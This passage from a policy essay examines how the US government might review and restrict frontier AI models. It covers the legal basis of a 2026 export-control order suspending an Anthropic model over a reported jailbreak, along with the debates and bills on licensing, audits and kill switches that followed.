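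Theft is another reason to start early. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, though he offers no evidence. A thief would have the model without classifiers or monitoring, as in the open-weights example. The thief could take it months before launch, or take a model the developer never meant to sell.

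An early review can't wait for a capability score, because testing the model is one of the dangerous steps. Officials could assume that the successor to a model over the line is also over it, and require precautions before the first test. The standard would also have to differ from the one for public release, because resistance to jailbreaks matters little when staff have switched the safeguards off. Inspectors would check whether the test environment is isolated, who can copy the weights, and how quickly someone would notice a model acting outside its task.

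Proposals differ on how much outsiders should see. ARI's October framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license independent auditors with access to developers' internal systems. The audits would normally be twice a year. Dillingham considers that far too seldom and wants the law to require continuous monitoring. At 2026's pace, a developer could release three new frontier models between audits.

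Requiring permission for each internal use would go too far. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and a long wait before every experiment would delay all research, including work on safeguards. Requiring developers to notify officials, contain the model and admit inspectors would cover most of the danger without a permit. OpenAI already accepts part of this in principle. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and in August it paused some internal work on Astra to add stricter ones. Inspectors could begin by checking whether developers follow their own policies.

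## Which test a government can apply fairly and lawfully

Officials need legal authority to inspect a laboratory, require a test or take a model offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no statute written for the release of AI models, so it relied on export law, which Krikorian called "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

### The law behind the June 12 letter

Mayer Brown identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a country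 such as China or Russia.

BIS can send this kind of letter to a single company in private, and the requirement takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this lets BIS skip the usual rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

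The deemed-export rule extended the order to foreigners inside the United States. It applies when a company releases controlled technology or source code to such a person. The regulations treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

### What exactly is the export?

Anthropic's customers send prompts to the company's servers and get replies, but they never receive a copy of its models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that access to a capability crosses the border while the weights stay in the United States. Lawyers therefore disagree about what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers whether it was the weights, the model's outputs, or access to the running model.

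The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never see the weights. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could have kept out some of the researchers the company needed to fix its safeguards. A jailbreak is irrelevant under this theory, because getting past a refusal doesn't give anyone the weights.

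Treating access as the export would cover every foreign customer, but it has the weakest support in past practice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

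Commerce would probably answer that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy a model through its answers, so access might transfer the technology gradually. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes many prompts, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for cutting off a customer who asks ten questions a day.

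The third theory is the most promising for the government. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working exploit might qualify, and the model plainly releases its reply to the user. A jailbreak would matter under this theory because it could let a foreigner obtain an output that the classifiers would otherwise block. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular outputs, and did not identify which controlled items those outputs would help anyone to make. A ban on all foreign use would also need further justification, since most replies have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein writes that the government would have to show that Anthropic's guardrails were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

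### Other doubts about the order

The military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, but the order covered every country. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds "without precedent". A defender of the order could say that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade, since a foreign intelligence service can open an account through someone in Canada. That is a fair point about enforcement, but it doesn't explain why officials could not have approved known hospitals and banks abroad.

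In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the BIS head, took the position in July that letters imposing such controls need no interagency review. That position addresses the use of letters, but not obviously the separate requirement in section 4817.

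Not all export lawyers criticize the government's case. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds it persuasive. She writes that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the conservative course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This describes well how officials use export controls in an emergency, but it assumes that a hosted model's reply is an export.

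Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after the letter's text became available, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". It also considers sanctions law, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

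Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks Legion's most important argument was the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion dropped the case once the models returned, so the court never ruled on the company's arguments.

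Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use the same law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category of its export list. This would in effect be a capability threshold for every company. It would give developers notice, but BIS would still have to show that serving a hosted model to foreigners is an export.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

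With a published threshold, a developer knows before launch that its model will need a review. A jailbreak can be found at any time after launch, when customers have already built products on the model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* cites the research firm Gartner as saying that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

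A jailbreak report may also come from a rival. Amazon invests in Anthropic, but Rasser also considers it a competitor and objects that its private report to a cabinet secretary triggered the shutdown. Kessler denied that the order "was based on a phone call" and said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks. Officials can check a reported jailbreak by running the same prompts, whatever the rival's motives. But if companies can trigger reviews of their rivals' models, they have a reason to search harder for jailbreaks in those models than in their own.

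Developers cannot plan for a classified benchmark or easily contest its result, so keeping the benchmark classified removes much of the threshold's advantage. The June 2 framework therefore gives better notice than the June 12 order mainly because its review comes before customers depend on the model.

The two tests also need different evidence. Testers can often reproduce a jailbreak within hours, but then have to work out whether its output helps an attacker. Capability scores take longer to collect and have wide margins of error. Rasser proposes combining the two tests, with a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour emergency review of any serious claim afterwards. Reviewers could finish the emergency review in that time because they would already have measured the model before release. If officials had had these measurements for Fable 5 in June, they could have compared Amazon's outputs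 with what the unguarded model and its rivals were known to do.

Commerce published neither a threshold nor a technical finding in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls the decision "entirely arbitrary", because officials had not relied on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, complains more narrowly that no published standard specified which findings would lead to which restrictions, even though CAISI could already test models with their safeguards removed.

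The House members asked for the test reports, the names of the organizations that produced them, and the results for comparable models. In July, Kessler identified CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models, but he gave no results in the testimony that S&P Global reported. The government may have had good evidence, but nobody outside the government could check it.

Anthropic had little opportunity to contest the order. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes instructions to apply for a licence through a BIS website and says the controls would stay in force until BIS changed them. Applying for a licence doesn't require officials to defend their original finding before anyone independent. Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government. Officials would need an independently validated finding and a written decision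 to impose a restriction, which would lapse if they missed their deadlines and could be reviewed by courts.

These protections matter more when officials and a company are already in conflict. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to drop the company. A trigger that leaves officials so much discretion makes retaliation hard to rule out, although these events don't prove it and Commerce, not the Pentagon, made the decision. If the government published a threshold and every company's result, outsiders could at least see when it treated two similar models differently.

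### What the testers can handle

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. A team that size couldn't investigate every jailbreak reported across the industry, so it would need developers or an outside clearinghouse to identify the serious ones first.

Congress could budget for capability tests, because their number is easier to predict than the number of new jailbreaks. If five leading developers each released a frontier model every 49 days, the median gap reported for 2026, officials would have about 37 models a year to test. Even if CAISI had spent all $30 million on its 40-plus evaluations, each would have cost less than $750,000. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about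 $84 million a year, or roughly $2.3 million for each of the 37 models. These averages are crude, because the agency also has to design harder tests and secure the computers it runs them on.

A capability test that is easier to administer may also cover more models. Hoefer distinguishes between a rule that covers any model with a sensitive ability and one that covers only models that add something to what adversaries can already get. The second rule requires officials to track models worldwide. He warns that agencies will drift towards the first because it is much easier to administer, whether or not it is the better policy. The first rule would cover many models that give attackers nothing new. That is tolerable for a 30-day examination, but the rule would be a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

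### The case against licensing

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he argues that general-purpose AI poses too many kinds of risk for one agency to manage. He also argues that AI companies and anti-AI groups would both put political pressure on the agency, and that it would hold too much power over a technology the whole economy uses.

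Ball would still require developers to be open about the gravest risks, and he would fund CAISI and other government agencies to test for dangers to national security. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models, would inspect the largest developers and check whether their safeguards work as claimed. They could also answer officials' questions.

Ball's objection about scope is strong against a general licence for AI but weaker against a review limited to hacking and biological weapons. The June order makes his worry about concentrated power more credible, but officials issued it without a licensing law, so declining to pass one does not prevent the abuse he fears. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Ball called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales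 to China at the same time.

Private inspection is also limited because an inspector can report that a safeguard has failed but cannot make the developer act. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The June 2 order's bar on mandatory licensing applies only to the order's own framework and leaves Commerce's export powers unchanged, so it supports Ball's position less than it seems to. Ten days after the order, Commerce used those powers, and critics told Axios that the result amounted to licensing. In July Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.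 A developer that hears this will not regard the review as entirely optional.

Several people who objected to the June order therefore want Congress to openly grant the government a limited power to block model releases. Dario Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay that month, before the letter arrived. Under his proposal, the government could block or deter the release of a model that a third-party assessment found to pose unacceptable risks, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

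Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would limit the government much more. The government could stop a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

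This test is based on expected harm, so both a model's ability and its safeguards would count. On the public evidence, Commerce would have struggled to meet it with Amazon's finding, because weaker models could reproduce that finding. The developer would get a hearing before a judge, which it did not have in June. But the bar is very high, and a developer has an obvious interest in keeping it there. A model that helped criminals shut down one hospital after another might never pose a foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage.

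Rasser would give officials a range of responses. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while a moderate increase in the risk of misuse could mean narrower access and more logging. Officials could temporarily restrict a model if it had a high-risk capability and people could bypass its safeguards. They would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. This makes a shutdown over a small finding less likely, although officials would still have to agree on how to categorize each finding.

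### Washington from September to December

The White House accord of September 29 deals with safeguards and states no capability level, at least as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises it. Six companies promised internal controls on dangers such as cyber and biological misuse, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The one-page accord is voluntary, and on legislation it says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". An auditor might find that a classifier is failing, but the accord doesn't say what the government would do then.

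An executive order signed the same day directs agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order imposes no duties on companies. The order does require the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November. If Congress adopted that definition, it could change which products some laws cover.

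In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on standards for advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. If "attempts" included every failed jailbreak, officials would receive far more reports than they could read. A duty to report successful bypasses above a stated severity would be more useful.

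RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three subjects, including "model control and accountability". Sacks, who publicly defended the June order, was co-chair of the council in June and is an outside participant in the Force. The report is due around the start of February 2027, counting from its announcement on October 4.

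Bills in Congress are more specific about what would trigger government involvement. The table draws on MeriTalk for Gottheimer's bill and on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) for the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Bill | What starts government action | Role of capability | Role of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The planned release of a covered model, or its deployment after a substantial change | The National Security Agency examines whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release generally depends on carrying out the agency's recommendations |
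| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that the company must report to Homeland Security within 15 days | None directly; the bill covers systems by training cost and revenue | The company must be able to shut the system down |

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to a mandatory capability review. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could launch the model. A jailbreak found after launch would not by itself start another review, though a large enough repair might count as a substantial change.

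Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Incidents during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or other structured testing would not trigger this power, so officials would have to wait for something to go wrong outside a test. Amazon's finding came from researchers testing Fable 5, so it probably would not have qualified.

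The FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Obernolte and Trahan, focuses on companies' risk management, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding new duties for developers in those areas, but according to a summary Trahan released on November 19, it would now let more protective state laws stand.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But the form of AI legislation is not yet clear, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models. Democrats don't have enough seats to override a presidential veto alone, so any law that replaces the measures improvised in June will need either Trump's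 signature or votes from many Republicans.
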